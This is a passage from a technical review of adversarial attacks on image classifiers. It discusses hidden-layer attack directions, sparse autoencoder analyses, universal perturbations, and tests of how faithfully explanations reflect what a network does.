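The directions also came from the same attacks they were meant to explain. A stricter test would extract them from half the images and add them to the clean activations of the other half. It would also compare them with random directions of equal strength and with directions from attacks on other targets. If a random direction changed the label at a similar $\gamma$, the extracted directions would explain little. The paper does not compare them with random directions.

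### Directions that attacks on one target share

If attacks that target "taxi" use a feature that the network associates with taxis, the same directions should appear whether the original image shows a zebra or an orange. Mikriukov and colleagues compared all 63 directions from attacks targeting "taxi" in ResNet-50, three for each combination of seven source classes and three attack methods. Grouped by cosine similarity, the directions formed two large clusters of about 20 and several small ones of about 3.

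There are 21 combinations of source class and attack method, so each large cluster could contain roughly one direction from nearly every combination. The large clusters did include directions for attacks that started from vehicles, animals and fruit. A cluster of 3 could contain a direction that the three methods share for a single source class. Mikriukov and colleagues also found at least one large cluster for other targets and networks. Adversarial patches gave the most distinct directions.

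The similarities should be discounted somewhat, because directions without negative entries cannot have a negative cosine similarity. Two long vectors whose entries are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Directions from matrix factorisation usually have many entries near zero, which lowers this figure. The clusters also stood out from other directions in the same comparison, so they are unlikely to result only from the lack of negative entries.

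Mikriukov and colleagues call the directions specific to the target. Their comparisons support half of this claim, that the directions depend little on the source class. Each comparison involved a single target, so the large clusters could also come from a general disturbance that attacks cause whatever their target. Comparing attacks that target "taxi" with attacks that target "banana" would rule this out if the directions differed.

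The directions probably differ between target classes, at least in ResNet-50's last block. Every attack that targets "taxi" has to raise the "taxi" score through the same weights, and PGD follows gradients that pass through those weights. For the same reason, a shared direction at this depth is little help in working out what the attack changed in the picture. A shared direction in the middle of the network would be more surprising, but Mikriukov and colleagues extracted directions only from late layers.

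A direction may also be specific to one trained copy of a network. In *Adversarial Example Decomposition*, He, Lou and colleagues (2018) attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, then computed a second perturbation that worked on nine retrained copies. They removed the first perturbation's component in the direction of the second. The remainder fooled the original network on 60.2% of images, compared with 68.3% for the full perturbation. On five further copies, the rate fell from 46.7% to 20.3%. The study used untargeted attacks and directions in pixel space, so the figures do not carry over directly to hidden layers. Still, much of what makes a perturbation effective can depend on the random starting values used in training, and Mikriukov and colleagues studied one trained copy of each network.

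### Attacks aimed at hidden layers

An attacker can also aim at the hidden activations themselves. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes an early attack of this kind, which Sabour and colleagues introduced in 2015. It takes a source image $x$ and a guide image $x_g$ of another class, and changes the source so that a chosen layer responds as it does to the guide. In the form given by *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019), the attack solves

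$$\min_{x'}\;\lVert h_k(x')-h_k(x_g)\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty<\varepsilon,$$

where $h_k$ is the chosen layer. Neither a target label nor a logit appears in it. When Sabour and colleagues converted the resulting activations back into pictures, the pictures resembled the guide image, although the attacked image still looked like the source. The method in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) follows the same kind of gradient towards any activation pattern the attacker specifies, whether or not a real image produces it.

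These attacks show that an inconspicuous perturbation can make a hidden layer represent something close to a different picture. The whole-object description can therefore be correct, at least when the attacker aims for that result. An ordinary targeted attack only has to produce the target label, so it can stop much earlier. In the VGG-16 experiment by Dong and colleagues, such attacks moved the late activations only part of the way to the target class.

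### Counting features with sparse autoencoders

Three directions are a coarse description of a layer that may represent thousands of features. A sparse autoencoder gives a finer one. It is a small network trained to rewrite an activation vector $h$ as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. In the version used by Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, the two steps are

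$$f(h)=\operatorname{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(h)+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most entries of $f(h)$ are zero. The remaining entries are the active features. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions, and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction of $h$.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 and counted the active features for 100,000 images per condition. They compared clean images with images perturbed by either PGD or the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues.

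| Layer | Clean | Single-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

In the last stage, PGD nearly tripled the number of active features. This fits the steep late decline in similarity and supports the view that an attack works through many changes acting together rather than by altering a single part. Gorton and Lewis expected such an increase from their theory that attacks exploit interference between overlapping features.

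The extra 225 features may have little effect on the label, because a feature counts as active however weakly it activates. The autoencoders were also trained on ordinary activations, so if attacked activations are unlike that data, an autoencoder may need many features just to approximate them. Gorton and Lewis do not report a count for random noise or a check on how well the autoencoders reconstruct attacked images.

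An exploratory study by Stevinson and colleagues includes both kinds of control. They used existing autoencoders with 49,152 features for each layer of a CLIP vision transformer, and compared 10,000 original images with successfully attacked versions whose pixels had each changed by at most 0.02. They first replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, ran the remaining layers, and measured how often the label was correct.

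| Input | No replacement | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Attacked | 0% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| Random noise | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 85% |

At the first three depths, clean images kept their correct labels after reconstruction, and nearly all attacked images stayed misclassified. The features therefore seem to contain most of what makes the attack work. The reconstruction was worse in layer 11, where it caused 14% of the clean images to be misclassified and corrected the labels of 11% of the attacked ones. The check would be stronger if it also recorded whether attacked images kept the same wrong label, because a poor reconstruction can cause errors of its own.

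Stevinson and colleagues then compared the features active in each original image with those active in its attacked and noisy versions, separately. One measure was the Jaccard similarity, the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in at least one. They repeated the comparison with a high and a low threshold for calling a feature active, which helps to separate strong features from faint ones. They present the overlaps as histograms, describe the work as preliminary and draw no conclusion about how many features an attack replaces.

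A low Jaccard similarity would be ambiguous, because both adding and losing features can lower it. In the last stage of ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis found an average of 126 active features before PGD and 351 after. Even if all 126 original features stayed active, the similarity would be only $126/351$, or 0.36. Added and lost features therefore need to be counted separately.

Nor does overlap show which features caused the wrong label. Stevens and colleagues describe an edit that could. They change chosen entries of $f(h)$ to get $f'$, reconstruct, and add back the part of $h$ that the autoencoder had failed to capture. The new activation is

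$$h'=h+W_{\text{dec}}\,(f'-f),$$

so it differs from the original only along the edited features. They used this on unattacked photographs, where changing features for bird markings changed the predicted species. Applied to an attacked image, the same edit could switch off the features that the attack had added, a few at a time, to find out which ones the wrong label depends on.

### Circuits on clean and attacked images

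Some researchers have recently looked for circuits, small sets of a network's components that are enough to reproduce its output on certain inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares two circuits from a ResNet on a CIFAR-10 picture of a bird and an attacked version of it. One circuit was found by testing sampled inputs, while the other is mathematically proven to hold for every perturbation up to a set size. In the first layer, the two share three filters, and the proven circuit contains one more. A filter that looks dispensable in sampled tests may therefore matter for some nearby perturbation. The difference between the clean and attacked pictures was mostly below the bird's outline. The published comparison covers only one image and the first layer, where the network doesn't yet represent birds.

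*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) extracts the circuit that carries an attack through a vision transformer. From pairs of clean and attacked images, the method computes the average normalised change in each component's activation and uses it as a direction for steering the network. This closely resembles the hidden perturbation of Mikriukov and colleagues, but the method intervenes only along the circuit's connections. The attacks are typographic, which means that a misleading word is added to the picture and the model's answer follows the word instead of the object. Because the letters are visible and have a meaning that the model may have learned, a different circuit may carry a PGD perturbation.

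## When a perturbation visibly resembles the target class

A perturbation that PGD computes for one image on an ordinary network usually looks like noise when magnified. Recognisable pieces of the target class, such as heads or wheels, tend to appear when one perturbation has to work on many images or when the network has had adversarial training. Attackers can also get recognisable shapes by searching only among pictures that an image generator can produce, though these shapes often belong to a class other than the target. In all of these cases, something besides the goal of causing the wrong label favours a recognisable pattern.

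### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes the label of most images when an attacker adds it to them. To compute targeted ones, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, used PGD to minimise the average loss over a set of images:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(x+\delta,\,t)\big].$$

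The universal perturbations were made for a ResNet-18 that sorted ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes. When magnified, they showed dog and cat heads, birds, mushrooms, and outlines of cars and trucks. Perturbations made for single images, with the same network and the same $L_2$ limit of 6, showed nothing a person could identify. On a 224-by-224 colour image, this limit allows a change of about 4 brightness levels out of 256 if every value changes equally. Recognisable patterns can therefore appear without loosening the size limit.

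Park and colleagues tested whether the network responds to the recognisable parts of a perturbation. They cut 64 random squares, each 80 pixels wide, from one perturbation, added each square separately to images, and recorded how often the network output the target. The most effective squares were also the easiest to recognise, even after the researchers scaled them all to equal strength. They judged recognisability by eye, but measured the success rates by adding the squares to images and running the network.

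Why would averaging over images bring out a pattern? Write the gradient for image $i$ as $g_i=c+u_i$, where $c$ is common to all images and $u_i$ depends on the particular picture. The average over $n$ images is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i=c+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i.$$

Suppose each $u_i$ is ten times as long as $c$ and the $u_i$ point in unrelated directions. The average of $n$ of them is then typically $10/\sqrt{n}$ times as long as $c$. With one image, the picture-specific part hides the common part. With 100 images the two are equally long, and with 256 the common part is 1.6 times as long. In Park and colleagues' experiments, clear patterns appeared only with about 64 images or more.

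This arithmetic doesn't explain why the common part looks like a bird. A likely reason is that a universal perturbation can't depend on features of any particular picture, such as a pointed part of a mug, so it has to supply the evidence for "bird" by itself.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, measured how much such a perturbation determines the output. They ran VGG-19 on an image alone, on a perturbation alone and on the sum of the two, then correlated the 1,000 logits from each separate run with those from the sum. They first checked this measure on 1,000 pairs of photographs. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of these cases it was the photograph whose logits correlated more strongly with those of the sum.

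When a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" was added to an image, the resulting logits correlated more with the logits for the perturbation alone than with those for the original image, and the correlation with the original image was close to zero. When random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 was added instead, that correlation was 0.91. Zhang and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations contain features of their own, and that the image acts as noise to them.

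By contrast, when an ordinary PGD perturbation was classified alone, its logits correlated only weakly with those of the attacked image. The attacked image's logits still resembled the original image's, even though the label had changed. Zhang and colleagues think that such a perturbation forms target features only in combination with its image. Their main comparison uses one photograph and one target, but it fits a result from Park and colleagues, who found that perturbations made for a single image succeeded no more often than chance once they were shifted by more than eight pixels, while universal perturbations kept some of their effect.

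### An algorithm that draws out the pattern

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, use this kind of attack to show what a network has learned about a class. Their method works with a "seed" photograph and a pool of about 250 others, none from the target class:

1. Apply the current perturbation to the seed and to 31 photographs from the pool, and compute each one's gradient for the target label.
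2. Average the gradients, giving the seed half of the total weight.
3. Smooth the result over successive steps. Try a step in this direction and one in the opposite direction, and keep whichever gives the target the higher average probability.
4. If the perturbation's $L_2$ length exceeds 10, shrink it back to 10.
5. Repeat until the target's average probability reaches 0.8.

A second procedure refines the perturbation. Jalwana and colleagues pass the perturbation alone, without a photograph, through the network's convolutional layers and average the last feature maps over all channels. They enlarge the resulting map to the size of the image, multiply the perturbation by 5 where the map is above a threshold, and erase it elsewhere. They repeat this refinement after every 50 steps of the main procedure, up to 300 steps.

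The resulting patterns for VGG-16 contain shapes that people can associate with the target, such as nails or centipedes. Different seeds gave different patterns for the same class. The researchers found similar patterns for ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2, again judging by eye.

The refinement doesn't create the patterns, since in the "nail" example they had emerged before it began. But it erases everything outside the most active areas, so the final picture looks tidier than an unrefined perturbation and doesn't reliably show where one acts.

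Jalwana and colleagues used a size limit comparable to those of other attacks, but for a different purpose. Repeatedly shrinking the perturbation weakens all of it, and the only changes that stay strong are those that later steps keep reinforcing because they help across many images. A length of 10 allows each pixel value to change by about 7 brightness levels if the change is spread evenly. If the refined pattern covers only a tenth of the image, the same length allows changes of about 21 levels there, which are much easier to see.

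*Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2021) computed perturbations designed to make a network label any image of one class as another, such as ostriches as zebras, while leaving the labels of other classes unchanged. When each pixel value could change by at most 15 brightness levels, the average success rate over ten pairs of classes was between 71% and 86%, depending on the network. Between 24% and 37% of images from other classes also received the target label, so the perturbations were still partly universal.

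Akhtar and colleagues ran the attack with no limit on the perturbation's size until it fooled VGG-16 on every test image of the source class. The resulting perturbation repeated features of the target class across the image rather than turning one object into another. These features were more pronounced when the two classes looked less alike.

Removing the limit didn't necessarily make the perturbations very large. In a separate experiment on MobileNet-V2, unlimited perturbations that succeeded on 95% of training images had average lengths equivalent to 9 to 19 brightness levels per value, compared with about 12 for the $L_2$ limit in the earlier tests. Removing the limit probably makes the patterns clearer, but averaging over images matters more.

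### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training includes an attack in the training objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner step searches for the most harmful perturbation of each training image, and the outer step adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the perturbed image. Jalwana and colleagues report that Tsipras and colleagues found visible features of the target class in perturbations that fool networks trained this way.

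The linear scorer from earlier suggests why. Suppose that pixel $i$ has an average value of $0.5+\mu_i$ in target images and $0.5-\mu_i$ in source images. With a suitable constant, a weight $w_i$ adds $w_i\mu_i$ to the correct class's average lead. An attacker who can change the pixel by $\varepsilon$ reduces that lead by $\varepsilon|w_i|$. The pixel's best net contribution under attack is therefore

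$$|w_i|\,\big(|\mu_i|-\varepsilon\big),$$

which is positive only if the difference $|\mu_i|$ is larger than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.03$, a pixel with $\mu_i=0.01$ helps an ordinary classifier a little but is a liability under attack, so adversarial training pushes its weight towards zero. A pixel with $\mu_i=0.2$ is still worth using.

For a linear scorer, the gradient with respect to the image equals the weights. After adversarial training, it is therefore large mainly where the two classes clearly differ, such as at the strokes that distinguish a 3 from a 7. This is only an analogy for a deep network, whose gradient changes from image to image. But adversarial training has a similar effect on both, because a pattern that an attacker can easily reverse within the perturbation limit does little to reduce the loss.

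Attacks on such networks can transform a whole picture. Jalwana and colleagues generated images of chosen classes by attacking an adversarially trained ResNet with an $L_2$ limit of 40, equivalent to about 26 brightness levels per value. Of these cases, this comes closest to the whole-object description, but part of the resemblance came from the starting pictures. The researchers drew them at random from a distribution fitted to photographs of the target class, so they already had some of its typical colours and layout.

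Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, looked at which pixels these networks use. They prepared an ordinarily trained and an adversarially trained version of 36 network designs and applied integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. For an ostrich photograph, the map from an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 highlighted the head, body and legs, while the map from the ordinarily trained version highlighted feather texture and patches of background. This is an illustration, not a measurement over many images, but it fits the earlier finding that attacks on adversarially trained networks fall more on the object.

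They also used 2,000 ImageNet photographs to test whether attacks computed on one network fool others. The table gives the average accuracy of the networks under attack, so a lower number means the attack transferred better.

| Attack computed on | Adversarially trained networks | Ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained networks | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary networks | 48.1% | 32.9% |

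Awad and colleagues argue that adversarially trained networks rely on similar, more meaningful features, so a perturbation that disrupts them in one network also disrupts them in others. The transfer results are consistent with this but don't establish it. The attacks had no target class, so they can't show that perturbations resemble one. Each step of the attack followed integrated gradients, the same method that produced the maps, so the maps are not independent evidence of the mechanism. The attacks could also change pixels by up to 16 brightness levels, compared with 2 during the adversarial training.

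Visible resemblance to the target class doesn't guarantee good transfer. Park and colleagues found that their universal perturbations transferred less well to another ResNet-18 and to VGG-16 than single-image perturbations did. The universal perturbations also seemed to make less use of non-robust features.

### Searching through an image generator

An attacker can also restrict the search to natural-looking pictures. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) used BigGAN, a network that generates realistic images, and changed its internal activations instead of changing pixels directly. In the simplest version, they pasted its output over a sixteenth of a photograph as a patch. They optimised the patch over many photographs, positions and transformations, and penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels.

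Such a patch is easy to see, so the usual limit on perturbation size does not apply. The search method is partly responsible for the patch's recognisable appearance. The generator tends to produce coherent objects because it was trained on photographs, and the penalty suppresses fine noise.

The objects that an attack produces often aren't members of the target class. A patch that made a ResNet-50 label bees as flies contained coloured circles. Casper and colleagues guessed that the network associates bees alongside colourful balls with the label "fly", and tested this by pasting a photograph of a traffic light onto a picture of a bee. The network's label changed from "bee", at 55% confidence, to "fly", at 97%. This is much better evidence than the appearance of the patch alone, because the traffic light did not come from the attack and so can't contain a hidden pattern that the attack computed.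 However, the researchers tried up to ten natural pictures for most of these attacks and displayed the six best results out of 50 images, so the examples are weak evidence of how often pasting in a natural picture works.

In another version, Casper and colleagues penalised patches that a second classifier recognised as the target class. Many of these disguised patches still worked, so a patch doesn't have to look like the target to succeed. When they pasted real pictures of the target class instead, the network's average confidence in the target was only 0.24%. Looking like the target is therefore usually not enough, as the earlier comparison between a computed patch and a real toaster also suggested.

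### Do people lean towards the target class?

If perturbations contain faint features of the target, people might respond to them too. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often anticipate a network's labels for images designed to fool it, including patterns like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) disputed this. Agreement between people and networks fell to near chance when the experiments controlled for the choice of images and answers, and some of the agreement seemed to come from guesses based on superficial features such as colour.

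The images in the earlier studies were often visibly strange. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used natural photographs, with changes capped at 2 to 16 brightness levels. In its most informative experiment, 389 participants saw two versions of the same photograph, for example of an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". With no time limit, they chose the more cat-like image in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. They could not have answered both questions correctly by always picking the blurrier or more distorted version.

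At the smallest perturbation size, people chose the version that matched the attack in 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network not used to compute the attacks chose it in 85.3%. Over all four sizes, people's preference was about 6 percentage points above chance (95% confidence interval 5 to 7), and it grew with the size of the perturbation.

The effect falls far short of making people see a cat. In a separate task with single attacked images, participants made relatively few errors even with perturbations of 16 levels. The two-question design shows that people picked up information about the target class, but this could have been a slight tint or a few extra edges. Another experiment points towards edges. When participants compared attacks computed on transformers and on convolutional networks, they tended to find the transformer versions more target-like, and their choices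 correlated weakly (0.16) with the difference in edge strength between the two perturbations.

In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues computed each perturbation on six networks at once and made it work under random rotations, shifts and changes of size. Like averaging over many images, this favours patterns that don't depend on the details of one network or one exact view. People might respond less to a perturbation made with ordinary PGD on one network.

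### Whole objects or added parts

These cases give little support to the whole-object description of ordinary attacks. When Park and colleagues kept the network and the size limit fixed but needed the perturbation to work on only one image, the recognisable shapes disappeared. Ordinary attacks could still cause a whole-object change deeper in the network, which attacks aimed at hidden layers have shown to be possible.

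Adding a universal perturbation is like laying faint pieces of the target class over the photograph. The perturbation can dominate the logits, as Zhang and colleagues found, but it is the same for every image. It therefore can't follow the outline of each object or single out parts that already resemble the target, which *HINT* proposes perturbations do for some images.

Jalwana and colleagues regard adversarial perturbations in general as a primitive and subtle form of the target's visible features. On this view, a single-image perturbation would contain the same pattern as a universal one, hidden under noise specific to that image. One test is to compute both for the same target, remove from the single-image perturbation its component along the universal one, and rescale the result to the original size. If the attack still succeeds about as often, it does not depend on the shared pattern.

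## Testing an explanation by removing, restoring or adding what it names

If a heatmap marks a mug's handle as the reason for the label "bird", changing the handle should affect that label more than changing other parts of the picture does. Most faithfulness tests make such a change and run the network again. The best-known tests were developed for unaltered photographs and need some adaptation before they are useful for explanations of attacks.

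### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed the two scores that are now most common. To compute the deletion score of a heatmap:

1. Run the network on the image and record the probability of the class that the heatmap is supposed to explain.
2. Set the highest-ranked pixels to zero, a fixed number at a time, and record the probability after each step.
3. Continue until none of the original picture is left, then take the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed.

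A small area under the deletion curve is better because it means that the probability fell early. The insertion score starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Petsiuk and colleagues' heatmap method scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. These numbers are hard to judge because the comparison doesn't include scores for removing pixels in random order. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) evaluates the deletion and insertion curves relative to a random order.

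The replacement value, or fill, can matter as much as the order. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the insertion test starts from a plain canvas and the first pixels form an oval, the network may classify the image as a balloon. They started insertion from a blurred image to avoid the sharp edges that create such shapes. For deletion they used a constant value, because networks can often recover a small blurred area from its surroundings.

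Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods and found that the methods' ranking depended heavily on the fill. They proved that this happens even in linear models. For example, a linear model might score two pixels, A with a value of 0.9 and a weight of 1, and B with a value of 0.1 and a weight of $-2$. Setting A to zero lowers the score by 0.9, while setting B to zero raises it by 0.2, so the heatmap with the best deletion score ranks A first. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the score rises by 0.5 on average at A and falls by 1 on average at B, so the best heatmap ranks B first.

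A deletion test can favour attribution methods that treat pixels the way the test does. Picard and colleagues showed that, for linear models, filling deleted pixels with zeros makes RISE optimal. RISE also works by blacking out random parts of the image.

Insertion gave more stable rankings, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images quite unlike ordinary ones. The network often predicted a class confidently even when the image contained only fill. None of the existing fills that Picard and colleagues tested both removed information well and kept the images close to ordinary ones. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) therefore evaluates its heatmaps with two kinds of fill, which at least shows when a ranking depends on the fill.

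### Restoring clean pixels

The clean image supplies a replacement value for every pixel in the attacked image. Restoring these values in one region removes the perturbation there and leaves the object in place. A grey square over the mug's handle would remove both the perturbation and the handle, so either removal could cause a fall in the "bird" logit.

Write $m$ for the target's logit minus the source's, $\delta_R$ for the perturbation inside region $R$, and $\delta_{-R}$ for the rest of it. The whole attack raises the target's lead by $T=m(x+\delta)-m(x)$. Restoring $R$ removes the share

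$$\frac{m(x+\delta)-m(x+\delta_{-R})}{T},$$

and applying the perturbation only in $R$ produces the share

$$\frac{m(x+\delta_R)-m(x)}{T}.$$

Suppose the logits for "coffee mug" and "bird" are 10 and 4 before an attack and 7 and 9 after it, so $T=8$. Restoring the handle changes them to 9 and 8, which returns the label to "coffee mug" and makes the share removed $3/8$. Restoring the handle brought back 2 of the 3 points that "coffee mug" had lost, but removed only 1 of the 5 that "bird" had gained. The change at the handle therefore mainly weakened the evidence for a mug, so the restored label and the share removed do not support the claim that the attack turned the handle into a beak.

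It is therefore worth recording both logits as well as the label, as Xu and colleagues did for single squares. (The label could also change to a third class, which would not mean that the original evidence had returned.)

Every pixel in the restored image is within $\varepsilon$ of its value in a real photograph, so this test avoids the worst problems of grey or black fills. But the parts of a perturbation can depend on one another. For example, some attacks stopped working when Xu and colleagues erased the smallest changes.

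Nor does restoration show whether every attack needs to change the handle. Protecting the handle and recomputing the attack comes closer, but if the new attack fails, a better algorithm might still have succeeded, as Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Don't Lie to Me!* They use verification methods instead, which compute limits on a network's output over every perturbation of a given size. Adapted to a targeted attack, the quantity of interest is

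$$A(R)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon,\;\delta_R=0} m(x+\delta),$$

the largest lead that the target can reach while region $R$ stays unchanged. Verification gives an upper bound on $A(R)$. If the bound is below zero, no perturbation within the size limit can produce the target label without changing $R$. Together with one successful attack on the whole image, this proves that the target label requires a change in $R$.

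Fel and colleagues' importance score is weaker than such a proof. It is the bound with nothing protected minus the bound with $R$ protected. The two bounds may exceed their true maximums by different amounts, so the score can overstate or understate the importance of $R$. Methods fast enough for larger networks also tend to give looser bounds.

### Necessary and sufficient changes

Restoring a region tests whether its change is necessary for the wrong label, given the rest of the perturbation. Applying the perturbation only in that region tests whether its change is sufficient. The two tests can have opposite results. The table shows the target's lead in two imaginary attacks on the mug picture.

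| Perturbation present in | Either region is enough | Both regions are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither region | $-2$ | $-2$ |
| Handle only | $+1$ | $-2$ |
| Background only | $+1$ | $-2$ |
| Both regions | $+1$ | $+1$ |

In the first attack, restoring only the handle or only the background has no effect, because the change in the other region still produces the label "bird". Someone who tried only these two restorations would wrongly conclude that neither region matters. Both restorations could fail in this way if a later layer takes the maximum of two signals, so that the second adds nothing to the first.

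In the second attack, restoring either region brings back "coffee mug", but neither change works alone.

A Shapley heatmap would look the same for both attacks. In the first attack, whichever region is changed first adds 3 and the other adds nothing. In the second, the region changed first adds nothing and the other adds 3. Shapley values average over the two orders, so each region gets 1.5 in both attacks.

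Redundancy is easier to spot when the effects are additive. If the handle and the background each raised the lead by 3 independently, both would raise it from $-2$ to $+4$. Restoring one would then leave the label unchanged but reduce the lead to $+1$, a drop visible in the logits. In the first attack in the table, restoring one leaves even the logits unchanged.

A better test for redundancy is to look for the smallest set of regions whose restoration brings back the source label. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* mentions a related measure for ordinary images, the smallest change that alters the predicted class. In the first attack, both regions must be restored to bring back the source label, because either one alone is enough to cause the wrong label. A search that restores the most effective region at each step could miss this combination, since restoring any single region has no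 effect. Testing pairs or random groups of regions avoids this problem but requires many more runs.

The appropriate test depends on the explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues more generally that a faithfulness measure needs to fit the explanation's claim about the model. The statement "the attack works by changing the handle" could mean that the change at the handle is necessary, sufficient or both.

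### Swapping hidden activations

The same two tests work inside the network. The experimenter runs the network on the clean and the attacked image and stores the activations of one layer from each run. They then run the attacked image again, replace the values of some units in that layer with their clean values, and run the remaining layers. If the source label returns, the changes in those units were necessary for this attack. To test whether the changes are sufficient, the experimenter inserts the attacked values of the same units into a run on the clean image.

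Directions work in a similar way. If $\Delta h$ is the attack's change to a layer's activations and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the two edited activations are

$$h(x+\delta)-(v\cdot\Delta h)\,v \qquad\text{and}\qquad h(x)+(v\cdot\Delta h)\,v.$$

The left expression removes the attack's change along $v$. The right one adds that change to the clean activations, as Mikriukov and colleagues did in their one-component test.

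Overwriting every unit in a layer with its clean value should reproduce the clean logits exactly, which checks the procedure. In a ResNet, the check fails if the swap covers only the layers inside a block, because skip connections carry perturbed activations around them. The experimenter has to make the swap where the skip connection rejoins the main path. Because restoring every unit works, any explanation can pass this kind of test if it includes enough units. Experimenters should therefore compare the explanation's units with random sets containing the same number of units and a similar total change.

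Swapping a grid position is different from restoring the pixels beneath it, because receptive fields are large. *FAME* showed that, for a photograph of a bear, some positions in a late layer of ResNet-101 depended mainly on the bear's head or ear, while others depended on much of its body and the background.

Later layers can undo part of a swap. Suppose a layer divides its activations by their Euclidean length, a simplified form of the normalisation in vision transformers. An attack changes two channels from 0 to 4 and 3, and both count equally towards the target. Their length is 5, so the next layer receives 0.8 and 0.6, which add up to 1.4. If the experimenter sets the first channel back to 0, the second becomes 1 after the division. The total therefore falls by only 0.4, although the first channel had supplied 0.8. Restoring the second channel instead also leaves a total of 1, so the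 two channels look equally important. Recording the activations after each later layer, as well as the logits, would show where the effect of the swap shrinks.

Swapped activations can also be unrealistic, just as grey fills can make an input image unrealistic. Each value comes from a real run, but there may be no image that produces that combination of clean and attacked values. Swapping random sets of units helps to show how much disruption the mixing causes by itself.

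Even when the output behaves as an explanation predicts, the network may have reached it in another way. Zhang and McMillan (*Beyond Output Faithfulness*, 2025) demonstrated this by optimising heatmaps directly for the insertion score. To find the late-layer channels that supported each clean image's label, they set channels to zero one by one, each time choosing the one that lowered the label's probability most, until the probability had fallen by at least half. Then they repeated the insertion test with these channels still at zero. The optimised heatmaps kept 79% to 82% of their insertion scores, so most of each score did not depend on the channels that mattered for the original image.

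Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting. It calls for caution with any heatmap method that researchers tune on these scores. For example, Elliott and colleagues chose the layers for their hidden-layer penalty by the gap between the insertion and deletion scores, so good scores for their maps partly reflect that choice.

Rerouting could affect tests of attacks too. If the perturbation at the handle alone makes the network output "bird", it may do so through channels that hardly contribute when the whole perturbation is present. Comparing the hidden activations in the two cases would help detect this. A stronger check would be to set the channels that contribute to "bird" in the full attack back to their clean values and repeat the handle-only test.

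### Retraining the network

When a network fails on an image with many pixels removed, the cause may be the missing information or the image's unfamiliar appearance. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two by retraining. Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), takes every training and test image and replaces the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest with the average colour. They then train a new network on the altered images. If its accuracy is much lower, the removed pixels probably contained information that the remaining ones did not.

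Their results with randomly chosen pixels show why this control is needed. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs classified 76.7% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when 90% of the pixels were removed at random, but a network trained on images altered in this way reached 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore came from the difference between the altered images and the training images rather than from a lack of information.

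Hooker and colleagues applied the test to 18 ways of ranking pixels on three datasets, training five networks for each condition. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradient signals on the way back through the network) did no better than a random ranking. Averaging the gradients over noisy copies of the image did not help, but averaging their squares or measuring their variance did far better than random.

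Redundancy is also a problem here. If two parts of an image contain the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed. Hooker and colleagues therefore remove pixels in steps, from 10% to 90%, and look for a sudden drop in accuracy.

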